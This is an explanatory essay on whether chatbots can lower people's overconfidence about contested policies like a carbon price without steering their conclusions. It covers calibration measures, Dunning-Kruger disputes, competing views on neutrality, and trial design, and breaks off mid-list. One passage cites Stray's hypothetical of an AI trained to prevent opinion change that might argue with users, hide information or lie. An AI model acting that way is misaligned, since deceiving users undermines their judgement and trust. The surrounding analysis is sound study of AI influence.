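# Can conversational AI reduce overconfidence on contested policy questions without steering conclusions?

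## What it means to be overconfident about a policy

People are overconfident when they are more certain than their knowledge or record of being right supports, or when they think they understand something better than they do. Psychologists have studied overconfidence since the 1970s, mostly by giving people quizzes and asking how well they think they did. Political scientists took it up later, because citizens vote and argue about taxes, immigration and climate policy without having had much reason to study them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT now talk with very large numbers of people, and can supply missing facts, present the other side's case or ask users to explain their views. This might make people less sure of things they have little reason to be sure of, but it might also lead them to agree with the chatbot. On contested policy questions, where informed people disagree, many would welcome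 the first effect and object to the second.

### Five things a survey can measure

A carbon price is a charge on each tonne of carbon dioxide that people and companies emit. A survey about it can measure five things, and studies of overconfidence often use one as a measure of another.

| Term | Meaning | One respondent's result |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Where the person stands on the policy, from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour) | 6 |
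| Extremity | How far the position lies from the midpoint of the scale, whichever side it is on | 2, since the midpoint is 4 |
| Certainty | How sure the person says they are that their position or answer is right | 90% on each factual answer |
| Self-rated understanding | How well the person thinks they understand the way the policy works | 6 out of 7 |
| Accuracy | How many factual questions about the policy the person answers correctly | 7 out of 10 |

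People can combine extremity, certainty and self-assessed knowledge in almost any way. Someone who wants a modest carbon price and nothing bigger may choose the midpoint and be entirely certain of that view. Someone else may choose 7 because a party they trust supports the policy, and readily admit to knowing little about it. If that person later moves from 7 to 5, their answer is less extreme and closer to the opponents' position, but the change doesn't show whether they have become more or less certain.

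Some of the five are correlated across a population, which is probably why researchers substitute them for each other. In *Overconfidence in Political Behavior*, Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015) used a nationwide survey of more than 3,000 American adults and found that overconfidence predicted more extreme ideology, stronger party identification and a greater likelihood of voting. Because this finding compares different people, it does not show that making one person less certain would make that person's position more moderate.

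People's self-rated understanding can rise even when their accuracy doesn't. *Metacognitive effects of attitudinal (in)congruence on social media* reports an experiment in which information that matched people's attitudes felt easier to process than information that clashed with them, and led them to rate their own knowledge of the issue higher. According to the Ford School at the University of Michigan, Michael Hall and Kaitlin Raimi found that the people most convinced that their views were better than everyone else's had the largest gap between what they thought they knew and what they actually knew.

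### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that the word "overconfidence" covers. *Overestimation* is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student who got three quiz answers right believes it was five. *Overplacement* is ranking oneself too high against other people. *Overprecision* is being too sure that an answer is correct. Researchers often test overprecision by asking people for a numerical range, such as one they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. These 90% ranges contain the true figure less than half the time.

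Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but believe they did worse than others; on easy tasks, they underestimate their scores but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. Suppose a person expects to get 5 out of 10, takes a hard quiz and comes away feeling that they got perhaps a 3. Such feelings are unreliable, so a sensible guess lies between the two, say at 4. If the true score is 3, the person has overestimated it. The person has even less information about everyone else, so they guess that others scored closer to the original 5, say 4.5. They therefore also believe, wrongly, that most people beat them.

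How a carbon price affects an economy is a hard question, so on this account we should expect many people to overestimate how well they understand it without thinking they understand it better than their neighbours do. Overprecision is the most persistent of the three errors in Moore and Healy's review, and the closest to what people ordinarily mean by "too certain about a policy". It is less clear whether overprecision is a trait of the person or depends on the question. Li (2024) reports in a conference poster that overestimation and overplacement are not stable across tasks, and that overprecision might be, depending on how researchers ask about it. It therefore seems safer to call particular answers overconfident than to apply the label to the people who give them.

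### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. For example, a person is well calibrated at 70% confidence if about 70% of the answers they gave with that confidence were right.

The Brier score measures error as the average squared difference between the probability a person stated for each answer and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). Lower is better. The respondent in the table is right 70% of the time and always says 90%. Each right answer scores 0.1 squared, or 0.01, and each wrong one scores 0.9 squared, or 0.81, so the expected score is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

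If the same person said 70% each time, the expected score would be 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. The score improves even though the person still favours the same answers. This is the basis for hoping that a conversation could reduce overconfidence without changing people's conclusions.

But if the person said 50% on everything, the score would be 0.25 again. The score penalizes too much doubt here exactly as much as it penalized too much confidence, because both are 20 points away from how often the person is right. In general, someone who is right with frequency *p* and always states probability *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term depends on what the person knows, and only the second depends on how sure they say they are. The second term grows at the same rate whether *q* is too high or too low.

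A chatbot that made everyone less certain by the same amount would harm some people. If someone is right 95% of the time but says they are 90% confident, talking them down to 70% would worsen their expected Brier score from 0.05 to 0.11. The chatbot must instead aim for confidence that matches each person's record, which may mean making well-informed people more certain.

### The parts of a policy question that have answers

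The Brier score needs an outcome, and only some of what people disagree about in a policy ever has one. Consider a proposal to charge 50 dollars for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Part of the disagreement is factual:

- how far emissions would fall over ten years
- how much electricity and petrol bills would rise
- whether poorer households would come out ahead if the government paid the revenue back to citizens
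- whether factories would move abroad.

Another part of a policy question concerns values, such as how much people now living should give up for people not yet born, or whether it is fair to charge a rural driver who has no bus to take. Answers to these questions can't be scored as 1 or 0 against later observations.

Even the factual questions can be hard to score. The fall in emissions has to be measured against a world without the charge, and nobody can observe both worlds. If the legislature rejects the proposal, forecasts of its effects can never be checked. Researchers therefore have to score people on related questions with known answers, such as what happened to fuel prices in a country that already has a carbon price, and assume that people's confidence on those questions resembles their confidence on the rest.

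Certainty about a whole position could be unwarranted for two reasons. The position may rest on a factual belief that the person holds with more confidence than their track record supports, as when a voter opposes the carbon price because it is "certain" to double heating bills. Or the person may claim to understand how the policy works but be unable to explain it when asked, which the policy-explanation experiments are designed to reveal. Certainty about a value, by contrast, can't be scored for accuracy. Someone who would support a carbon price on grounds of fairness, however little it reduced emissions, holds a position that doesn't depend on emissions forecasts, though others may still argue against it.

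A person can know the science relevant to Covid-19 and still reasonably judge that the danger did not justify government restrictions, as McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*. They tested 537 British adults on biology and probability. Scepticism about vaccines, together with belief in pandemic conspiracy theories, accounted for 10% of the variation in scores, while doubt about whether the restrictions were proportionate to the risk accounted for only 2%.

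### How much overconfidence there is about politics

Much of the variation in estimates of overconfidence comes from how it is measured. The political scientist Ian Anson gave 1,209 people a quiz with questions such as which party controlled the House of Representatives, then asked how well they thought they had done. In Social Science Space's *Americans knowledge deficit and confidence surplus about politics* (2022), he estimated that around 70% were overconfident. A German survey on farming, *Do opinion leaders know more?* (2026), sorted 2,022 respondents by calibration on nine factual statements and found 1,045 overconfident, 579 underconfident and 398 acceptably calibrated.

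In a study published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied*, Erika Fulton and colleagues asked 216 American adults 60 questions about political figures, rules and issues, and had them rate their confidence after each answer. According to Dolan (2026), in *People with the least political knowledge tend to be the most overconfident*, the average participant showed small to moderate overconfidence, but the largest group was either underconfident or well calibrated. Such an average can hide many people who need no correction or who should be more confident.

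People also have some sense of which of their answers are weak. Graham (2019), in *Replication Data for: Self-Awareness of Political Knowledge*, asked Americans 24 factual questions about politics and how certain they were of each answer. Respondents were more often right when they were more certain, even on facts that embarrassed their own party, and they mostly described their wrong answers as low-certainty guesses.

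In *Measuring Misperceptions?*, Graham (2022) asked the same people the same questions twice, across five surveys. People who had been 100% certain of a correct answer gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time, while those who had been 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it about 0.75. Graham takes these wrong answers to be "miseducated" guesses, inferences made on the spot from something half remembered. A probability of 0.75 for a falsehood is still overconfident, but the confidence is less stable than a single survey would suggest. Because certainty in wrong answers can fall between surveys without any intervention, researchers who measure confidence before and after a chatbot conversation, with no control group, may credit the conversation with a drop that would have happened anyway.

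### Whether the least informed are the most overconfident

In 1999 the psychologists David Dunning and Justin Kruger reported that the worst performers on tests of skills such as logic and grammar overestimated themselves the most. Several researchers have since found this pattern, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, in politics. Anson found it in a study for *Political Psychology*, and Dolan reported in *People with less political knowledge think they know a lot about politics* (2018) that the effect grew when partisan identities were involved. Fulton's team found the widest gap between confidence and knowledge among the lowest scorers.

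Hall and Smith (2026), in *They Know What They Know and It Ain't Much*, looked for the Dunning-Kruger effect among students in an introductory politics course and found little sign of it. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, reports that 1,985 students over 11 semesters took a 42-question test and rated their knowledge of American politics from 0 to 10, where 10 meant feeling able to run a presidential campaign. About a third happened to take the test before rating themselves. Hall and Smith expected this to lower those students' ratings, but they rated themselves no lower than the others did. The average test score was about 60%, the average self-rating was modest, and the gap between the two was close to zero in every semester.

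The zero gap is weaker evidence than it seems. Hall and Smith compared each student's standing on the test with their standing on self-rated knowledge, using fifths of the sample and distances from the average. The average gap between these standings must be close to zero, even if every student is very overconfident. The failed reality check does not have this problem because it compares two groups' ratings, but the students chose the order themselves. Hall and Smith also reasonably note that people tend to assume they did well when asked about a test, but tend to answer "not much" when asked how much they know about politics in general.

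McIntosh and colleagues raise a broader statistical objection to the usual method, which subtracts a person's score from their own estimate of it. In one study they discuss, 2,043 hospital visitors took a quiz on Covid-19 and then rated their knowledge. The bottom quarter got about 35% right and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated themselves near 7 out of 10. Subtraction therefore gives an error of 35 points at the bottom and 15 at the top. This is the classic Dunning–Kruger pattern, even though no group had shown more insight than any other. When the researchers asked about each answer separately, the poorest performers were considerably less certain than the best. McIntosh and colleagues found the same in their own sample, where average confidence rose with knowledge from 2.0 to 2.7 on a four-point scale.

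Part of this dispute is about two claims that sound alike. The answer-by-answer data contradict the claim that ignorant people are more confident than knowledgeable people. But the gap between confidence and accuracy can still be largest among ignorant people, because confidence rises more slowly than knowledge. Someone who scores 35% but guesses they scored 70% overestimates their score by 35 points, whatever the reason.

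The cause of the pattern still matters for choosing a remedy. Dunning and Kruger proposed that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice. *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022) tested this by measuring skill on a separate set of trials. The pattern remained, but differences in performance explained nearly all of it and differences in self-insight almost none. Defenders reply that some of the original experiments, and later ones, are evidence against a purely statistical explanation, as *Unattractive people are unaware of their (un)attractiveness* notes. The critics' case currently seems stronger. If they are right, most people judge their own skill by similarly rough guesses, and a chatbot would do better to check particular answers than to look for a distinct group of people who lack self-insight.

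Nearly all of these studies ask about offices, institutions and other checkable facts. Both Hall and Smith and Fulton's team warn that their results may not carry over to more heated policy questions. There are also signs that overconfident people respond poorly to warnings and opposing views. The overconfident respondents in Anson's study read his warnings about political falsehoods and could report what they said, but did not change their attitudes. In South Korea, Han Lin and Yonghwan Kim surveyed 1,175 people, and 948 of them again a month later. *Political overconfidence worsens polarization in online debates* (Dolan, 2025) reports that, among those who overrated their political knowledge, talking with opponents online was associated with more hostile replies. The behaviour was self-reported, and the study cannot show which came first.

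### Steering

Overconfidence may not be spread evenly between political camps. Fulton's team found more of it among conservatives, although liberals and conservatives with high political knowledge were about equally accurate in judging themselves. Ortoleva and Snowberg (2015), in *Are conservatives overconfident?*, also found more overconfidence among conservatives in recent election years, but not in 1980 or earlier, and concluded that conservative ideas are not inherently tied to overconfidence. Dobbs, DeGutis and colleagues, in *Democrats are better than Republicans at discerning true and false news*, found that Democrats were better at telling true headlines from false ones but no better at knowing when they were right. If one camp is more overconfident on a question, even a fair correction will lower that camp's confidence more.

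Steering means moving people's conclusions towards one side of a question. A chatbot steers on the carbon price if the people who talk to it end up, on average, more favourable or more hostile to the policy than they would otherwise have been. This can happen without anyone intending it and without the chatbot saying anything false. True facts drawn from one side, or hard questions put only to opponents, can steer people as well as an argument can. A person who drops a position after learning that its factual basis was wrong may have an excellent reason, but the change still counts as movement. Whether anyone should object to it is a separate question. Researchers usually look for steering by measuring the net shift, which is the change in a group's average position compared with a control group.

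## Three views on whether a chatbot can raise doubt neutrally

Imagine a chatbot that asks its users how a carbon price would work, how sure they are of their view and what would change it. The users come away less certain than they were. Whether the chatbot has steered them is disputed, and the answers fall roughly into three views:

- On the separability view, a chatbot can lower certainty without steering, because how sure people are is a separate matter from which side they take.
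- On the steering view, lowering certainty is itself steering, because doubt costs some positions more than others.
- On the process view, direction is the wrong test. Influence is acceptable if it comes from a process that people on all sides could accept.

Much of the relevant writing is about related subjects, such as conspiracy theories, moral education and political bias in AI, so applying it to overconfidence about policy requires some inference.

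### The separability view

The argument depends on three premises: people can become less certain without changing their positions, questions can make them less certain without supplying a conclusion, and a chatbot can question both sides in the same way.

In a quiz, people can become less confident in their answers without changing them. Something similar may be possible in political conversation. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which a chatbot from the user's own political side unexpectedly disagreed with them, or one from the other side unexpectedly agreed. Hostility between partisans fell, but users' attitudes to the issues became neither stronger nor more moderate. This finding is about hostility rather than certainty, so it supports the premise only by analogy.

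The idea that questions need not supply conclusions comes largely from street epistemology, a conversational method associated with the philosopher Peter Boghossian. The questioner asks how sure someone is of a belief, how they came to hold it and whether that way of forming beliefs is reliable. On its website, the movement denies that this is a debating tactic or a form of manipulation, and does not promise that anyone's beliefs will change. *The Complete Street Epistemology Guide* (2019) asks questioners to start from "doxastic openness", meaning they accept that the other person may be right and are willing to change their own minds. It is unclear what such openness would mean for a chatbot, which can concede a point in one conversation and argue the opposite in the next.

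*Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks* describes a chatbot that borrows from this method. The chatbot asked people who believed a conspiracy theory for their reasons, then discussed their reservations. Its designers argue that because it introduces no facts or statistics, it is unlikely to mislead people with invented ones. They also think that prompting people to reflect, instead of trying to persuade them, respects their autonomy.

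A human questioner may go easier on allies than on opponents, but designers can give a chatbot the same instructions for every user. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) proposes a Socratic assistant, SocrAI, that would hold users to standards of logic, clear concepts and factual accuracy but take no stand on which values they should have. Lara would also not give it a human or animal form or let it imitate users' emotions, because people who grow attached to a machine are easier to manipulate.

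Designers could go further and leave policy out of the conversation, which would give the chatbot little chance to argue for either side. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (Mahjabin and Baten, 2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot taught people about intellectual humility, which is recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong and being willing to revise them. The chatbot then asked them to think of situations where humility would help. Mahjabin and Baten detected no difference in effect between Democrats, Republicans and independents, but with 400 participants they could easily have missed one. Their estimate of the difference in effect between Republicans and Democrats ranges from −0.14 to +0.27 points on a seven-point scale, compared with an overall effect of only 0.19 points.

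#### Objection: questions can push too

A questioner can strongly influence people's views without stating a conclusion. *Against Street Epistemology* likens the method to a cross-examination. The questioner pins down a belief so precisely that its holder has little room for evasion, then asks how they arrived at it and looks for incoherence. The paper argues that the questioner is trying to undermine the belief from the start, however friendly the tone. If a chatbot asks ten questions about how a carbon price might fail and none about what happens without one, its users will probably become more doubtful of the policy.

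Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, raise a different objection to Lara's assistant. They point out that the real Socrates had opinions and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They see a dilemma for any AI meant to improve people's moral judgement. An AI that only helps users to be consistent and well informed by their own standards preserves pluralism but cannot improve their judgement much, while one that nudges them towards particular values is no longer neutral. The same dilemma seems to apply to policy. A chatbot that checks only for consistency will not challenge a consistent but badly mistaken view of the carbon price, and one that does more must judge what is mistaken. Instead of a single neutral voice, Volkman and Gabriels would build several AI interlocutors, each trained in a different tradition of thought, to argue with the user and with one another.

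Lara replies that procedural standards achieve more than they appear to. Requiring judgements to be consistent, precise and factually grounded rules out many positions, including some popular ones, but still allows several incompatible positions. A defender can answer the complaint about loaded questions by saying that designers should pair each hard question for supporters with an equally hard one for opponents.

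Matching the questions would help, but someone still has to choose which beliefs to question. When the street-epistemologist chatbot's designers asked people to reflect on their doubts about ordinary claims, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism, conviction fell about as much as it did for conspiracy theories. They acknowledge that a malicious operator could use the technique to weaken true beliefs or political ones. The separability view therefore seems right that neutral doubt is possible in principle, but it gives little reason to expect a chatbot to be neutral just because it asks questions.

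### The steering view

Unlike quiz answers, beliefs about a policy affect people's positions on it. Suppose a voter wants lower emissions but opposes a carbon price because they fear it will double heating bills. They score the benefit of lower emissions at +3 and the harm of doubled bills at −5. If they are 90% certain that bills will double, the policy is worth 3 − 0.9 × 5 = −1.5 to them. If a chatbot merely asks how they know, and their certainty falls to 50%, the policy is worth 3 − 0.5 × 5 = +0.5, and to be consistent, they should now support it.

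#### Equal treatment with unequal effects

Even a chatbot that treated everyone identically could move the average when one side starts out surer than the other. The seven-point scale can be relabelled to run from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support). In a hypothetical group, fifty people support the carbon price at +3 and fifty mildly oppose it at −1.

| | Each of 50 supporters | Each of 50 opponents | Average of all 100 |
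|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | +3 | −1 | +1.0 |
| If every position halves | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| If everyone moves 0.5 towards the midpoint | +2.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 |

When every position halves, nobody changes sides and a referendum would still be tied. But the average falls from +1.0 to +0.5, and a newspaper could truthfully report that support for the policy had weakened. Halving every position always halves the average, which moves it towards the midpoint unless it was there already.

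If everyone instead moves by the same absolute amount, the average stays at +1.0, but only because the two camps are the same size. With 60 supporters and 40 opponents, the average would start at +1.4 and fall to +1.3. "Treating both sides alike" could mean asking the same questions, causing the same proportional change or causing the same absolute change, and none of these guarantees an unchanged average.

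Defenders of the separability view can fairly reply that the table shows people's positions, not how certain they are. The table applies to their view only if people who become less sure also choose less extreme answers, and some won't.

Doubt can still have political effects when nobody changes position, because people who are less sure may be less likely to act on their views. Ortoleva and Snowberg found that overconfident people were more likely to vote, and in one experiment people became less willing to donate to an advocacy group after trying to explain a policy. Suppose 40 of the 50 supporters and 20 of the 50 opponents would have written to their representative about the carbon price, and doubt stops a quarter of the writers on each side. Supporters would then send ten fewer letters and opponents five fewer, even though nobody had changed position.

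#### Deciding what to doubt

A chatbot's designers must decide which questions are open enough to raise doubts about, and on many subjects this is a political judgement. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, says it would be tiresome for an AI system to keep hedging about the shape of the earth. But if the user is a flat-earther, or an important policy depends on the answer, Stray thinks the system should include the best arguments for a flat earth and let them fail on their merits. Stray would choose which views to represent mainly by how many people hold them or are affected by them, and concedes that this is perhaps the hardest part of the proposal to get right.

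When a chatbot discusses a carbon price, its designers might treat the human causes of climate change as settled and the costs of the policy as open, or treat both as open. Supporters usually rely on the climate science and many opponents don't need to dispute it, so questioning it would mostly make supporters less confident. But if the chatbot doesn't question it, some opponents may think the chatbot is assuming the other side's premise.

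Designers also have to allow for people who have good reason to be certain, some of whom should be even more certain. Raising certainty may be harder than lowering it. Sevi and Mekik found in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It* that GPT-4 lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs more reliably than it raised it.

Leaving people at the midpoint is not neutral either. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that when seven chatbots were asked to rate Democrats and Republicans from 0 to 100, nearly all of them either declined or gave both parties 50. Giving both 50 amounts to judging them equally good rather than abstaining, and most committed members of either party would reject that judgment. An undecided public also usually keeps the laws it has, so spreading doubt evenly helps opponents of a carbon price in a country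 without one and supporters in a country that already has one.

#### Why neutrality may be impossible, and how to approximate it

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, make a more general case that no AI system can avoid taking sides. By political neutrality they mean not favouring some political viewpoints over others. Their argument from principle has four parts:

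- The idea of neutrality already favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility.
- No point on the political spectrum is neutral, because moderate views are political views too.
- Doing or saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.
- Nobody can confirm that a system is neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and its makers' true intentions are hidden.

They also give technical reasons. Developers train models on text and human ratings that carry political leanings. Models also produce their answers partly at random, so even a model that is balanced on average could give a biased reply.

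Some of these points count more than others against a chatbot that raises doubts. The point about moderate views applies to a chatbot that recommends compromise, but a chatbot can lower certainty without recommending anything. If saying nothing favours the stronger side, as the point about inaction holds, then leaving people overconfident isn't neutral either. And although nobody can trace every consequence of a chatbot, researchers can run a randomised trial to measure the net shift in opinion on a particular question.

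Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree. They propose eight ways for developers to get closer to it, each of which has a drawback.

| Technique | What it could mean for a question about a carbon price | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer | Users learn nothing |
| Avoidance | It says what a carbon price is, but not whether to have one | Users may be frustrated, and may take a plain fact for an endorsement |
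| Reasonable pluralism | It sets out all the reasonable views | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and weak ones may look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | It takes a side and labels its answer as biased | A label does not remove the influence |
| Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone alike, whatever their politics | It cannot adapt to the user, and the shared answer may be biased |
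| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning | It may reinforce that leaning |
| System transparency | Its developer publishes what is known about its leanings | Users who know of a bias may still follow it |
| Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings | Contradictory answers may confuse them |

Most of these would do little about overconfidence. Refusal leaves it unchanged, and mirroring users' own views would probably make it worse. The most promising are reasonable pluralism and uniform neutrality, which together would produce something close to the even-handed chatbot that supporters of the separability view recommend. Systems differ in how close they come to this. When Fisher and colleagues tested four models in early 2025, GPT-4o set out several reasonable views in 99% of its replies to political opinion questions, while DeepSeek's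 R1 took a side in about 21% of its replies. The researchers graded the text of the replies, not its effect on readers, so a model could score well and still sway people.

#### Objection: the steering view proves too much

If any change in average opinion counts as steering, then a good newspaper article and a school lesson on how taxes work also steer people. Stray describes what could happen if a developer trained an AI system to have no such effect on how people intend to vote, by penalising it whenever their intentions shifted. The system would work to stop people changing their minds, even for good reasons, and might argue with them, hide information or lie.

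The supporters and opponents in the table show the same problem. Suppose a conversation gives the fifty supporters good reason to halve their positions, from +3 to +1.5. To keep the average at +1.0, for a net shift of zero, the chatbot would have to move the fifty opponents from −1 to +0.5, which would turn them all into supporters.

A more careful defender of the steering view would stop demanding that a chatbot have no effect. They could argue that lowering certainty is a kind of influence that developers need to justify, and that calling it neutral lets them avoid doing so. They could add that a teacher reaches a few dozen people at a time and works among colleagues who disagree, while one company's design decisions can reach millions. This version is harder to dismiss, but it leaves open what would justify the influence. The process view is an attempt to answer that question.

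### The process view

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) observe that people will not agree on which way an AI system should move opinion about a carbon price, but may still agree on what a fair way of changing someone's mind is. If so, we can judge a chatbot by whether its influence resembles that of a fair process, without settling which side deserves to gain.

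As their model of a fair process, Hewitt and colleagues choose the deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed. Organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the subject in small groups and put questions to competing experts, then survey them again. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this answers three common worries about AI influence:

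- Influence might tilt politics towards one side. Talking to people who may disagree with you doesn't belong to any party, so the process is fair even when one group ends up moving more than the other.
- Influence might have nothing to do with the truth. Participants hear facts and objections they would otherwise have missed, so their new views are better informed.
- Influence might bypass people's own judgement. Participants who change their minds do so mainly because of reasons they themselves accept.

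They then compared the two kinds of influence and found that conversations with chatbots about 65 policy proposals tended to move Americans' opinions in the same direction as earlier deliberative polls had. They take this similarity as initial evidence, though not proof, that a chatbot's influence is acceptable.

Stray takes a similar position and would ask people from each side of a controversial subject whether an answer fairly includes their view, among others. Among answers that each side approves equally, the best is the one with the highest approval. Suppose one draft about the carbon price satisfies 85% of supporters and 30% of opponents, another satisfies 60% of each, and a third is so bland that it satisfies only 25% of each. Stray's rule picks the second. Stray accepts that the chosen answer may be very persuasive. The rule rests on equal respect for the people who disagree, and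 doesn't assume that their arguments are equally good.

Stray proposed this test for written answers, but it could also apply to questioning. Researchers would ask supporters and opponents of the carbon price whether the chatbot had treated their side fairly. If both groups said yes at similar and reasonably high rates, the fall in the average from +1.0 to +0.5 would not count against the chatbot.

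The process view is compatible with much of what Fisher and colleagues say. They allow that one limited kind of neutrality may be possible, in which people justify political principles without claiming that one way of life is superior. This kind of neutrality depends on everyone accepting underlying values such as tolerance. A process that all sides could accept requires something similar.

#### Objection: a process can favour a side

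Organisers of a deliberative poll have to decide what goes into the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues concede that no process can be entirely unbiased. They also acknowledge that the ideal behind deliberative polling comes from Western liberal democracy and that people in other traditions may not share it. Stray's approval test has a related weakness, since partisans tend to see even careful, balanced coverage of a heated subject as hostile to them. Stray suggests that on a question as bitterly contested as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, the best available answer might win the approval of only 20% of each side, which makes it hard to call the process acceptable to all.

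Hewitt and colleagues' method also does not fully fit the argument for judging the process, because it compares the direction opinions move with the direction they moved in the polls. A chatbot could match the polls through flattery or selective evidence, without sharing anything that made them fair. It could also fail to match them because it gave people better information than the organisers did. And since the method compares positions, it does not show whether anyone's certainty came closer to what they knew.

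Hewitt and colleagues anticipate most of this. They do not want developers to train chatbots to match the polls, and they say that similar results do not imply similar causes. They would use the comparison to find cases that need a closer look, especially those where a chatbot's influence benefits the company that made it. This is a sensible use, but it means that matching the polls can't settle whether a particular conversation was fair, and someone would have to examine the conversation too.

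Defenders of the steering view can also reply that after enough deliberative polls on carbon prices, everyone will know roughly which way opinions shift. A government that wants the policy could then promote the conversations because it expects them to increase support, turning a process that nobody objected to in advance into a campaign tool. Defenders of the process view can answer that public education and efforts to raise turnout can be used the same way, since people also support or resist them according to whom they expect to benefit. This answer has some force, but it suggests that a fair process includes fair decisions about when and on which subjects to use it.

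### Where the views part

Evidence could settle part of the disagreement:

- When people become less certain about a policy, do their positions move as well? The separability view needs cases in which they don't.
- Does the same conversation lower certainty by similar amounts among supporters and opponents?
- Can a chatbot lower the certainty of people who are often wrong without also lowering it among people who are usually right?
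- Are questions enough to lower certainty, or does it take new facts and opposing arguments, which give a chatbot more room to steer?
- Do people who become less certain vote, donate or campaign less, and does one side lose more activity than the other?
- Do chatbots change minds in the way that deliberation does, or only in the same direction?
- Would people on each side call the conversation fair, and would they still do so after learning which side had lost support?

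Other questions would remain even if researchers had all of these answers:

- Does fairness require equal treatment of the two sides, or equal effects on them?
- If people change position because they discover that they were too sure of a fact, does anyone have grounds for complaint?
- Who should decide which questions are contested, and by what standard?
- How much unwarranted doubt among well-informed people is an acceptable price for less overconfidence among everyone else?
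- Is it enough that all sides could accept a process, if everyone knows in advance which side it will help?

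## How to tell lowered certainty from a push towards one side

To show that a chatbot makes people less certain about a carbon price without steering them, researchers have to establish that the conversation lowered certainty and that positions did not move towards one side. The second is harder to establish, because a trial can seem to show no movement simply by being too small to detect it.

### A trial, step by step

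A suitable trial could run like this:

1. Researchers recruit both supporters and opponents of a carbon price.
2. They ask for each person's position on the policy, then ask separately how sure the person is of it, from 0% to 100%.
3. A computer assigns people at random to talk with a chatbot either about the carbon price or about something unrelated, such as travel.
4. Everyone answers the same questions again straight afterwards.
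5. Everyone answers them once more several weeks later.

With random assignment, the two groups differ only by chance at the start, but dropout can create systematic differences between them. If opponents of the carbon price dislike being questioned and quit, the people left in the chatbot group will favour the policy more on average, even though nobody has changed their mind. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, checked for uneven dropout in a trial that gave 1,500 British adults the same persuasive chatbot but varied the disclosures about it. Dropout was 6.3% in the group that saw no disclosure and about 8% in the other two, a gap that chance could easily explain. A trial about steering should also compare dropout between supporters and opponents.

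The control group has an unrelated conversation because talking to a chatbot might change people's answers whatever the subject. Hewitt and colleagues had a quarter of their participants discuss travel, partly because half of their topics were about chatbots and using one could have changed people's views. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, also used a chat on a neutral subject. By contrast, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a trial whose control group watched an unrelated 30-second video, while the chatbot group could talk for more than eight minutes. Some of the difference between those groups could come from the longer time or the novelty of the chatbot. A travel chat doesn't control for the effect of thinking about the policy, and ten minutes of thinking about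 carbon prices might make people less certain without any help. A third group that wrote about the policy without a chatbot would show how much the chatbot added.

Researchers need to recruit from both sides because people may move towards the middle as they become less certain. In a trial with only supporters, that shift would look like a push against the policy, and with only opponents it would look like a push in favour. Recruiting equal numbers from each side is convenient, but researchers then have to weight the result to match the population, because equal movements towards the middle cancel out only when the two camps are the same size.

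Each side's results also need separate analysis, partly because people at the end of a scale can move in only one direction. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues compared chatbots that argued for Donald Trump with chatbots that argued for Kamala Harris. Among Trump supporters who began less than 100% likely to vote, those who talked to the pro-Trump chatbot ended up 4.0 points more likely to vote than those who talked to the pro-Harris one. Among those who began at 100%, the difference was 0.8 points.

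Explaining their attitude in writing before the conversation might also produce some of the participants' doubt. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), participants rated a policy and then wrote such an explanation before they talked to the chatbot. That is harmless in a study of persuasion, but in a study of certainty, either both groups should write one or neither should.

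The follow-up checks whether the drop in certainty lasts and whether steering appears later. If certainty returns to its old level within days, the conversation achieved little. Someone who leaves the chatbot unsure but still in favour may also be easier for an advertisement or a relative to win over later. The control group has to answer the follow-up as well, because an event such as a jump in petrol prices could change people's minds in both groups in the meantime.

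Giving each participant both conversations, one after the other, can bias the comparison, even if it costs less. *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) shows how effects of the first conversation can distort results from the second. Suppose the carbon-price chat lowers certainty by 10 points, and 6 points of that doubt last through the travel chat for people who have the travel chat second. The first round correctly shows a difference of 10 points. The second shows only 4, because the control group is still doubtful, and averaging the two rounds gives 7. Liu and Zhang generally favour such designs, provided that researchers can argue that equal amounts carry over in both orders, which is hard to do when one conversation is meant to leave a lasting doubt.

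### Five measures of how far people moved

Let *x* be a person's position before the conversation, *y* the position afterwards and *m* the midpoint of the scale. Studies of influence on opinion mostly report some of the following:

- Net shift = (mean of *y* − mean of *x*) in the chatbot group, minus the same difference in the control group
- Average absolute change = mean of |*y* − *x*|, where the bars mean that a fall counts the same as a rise
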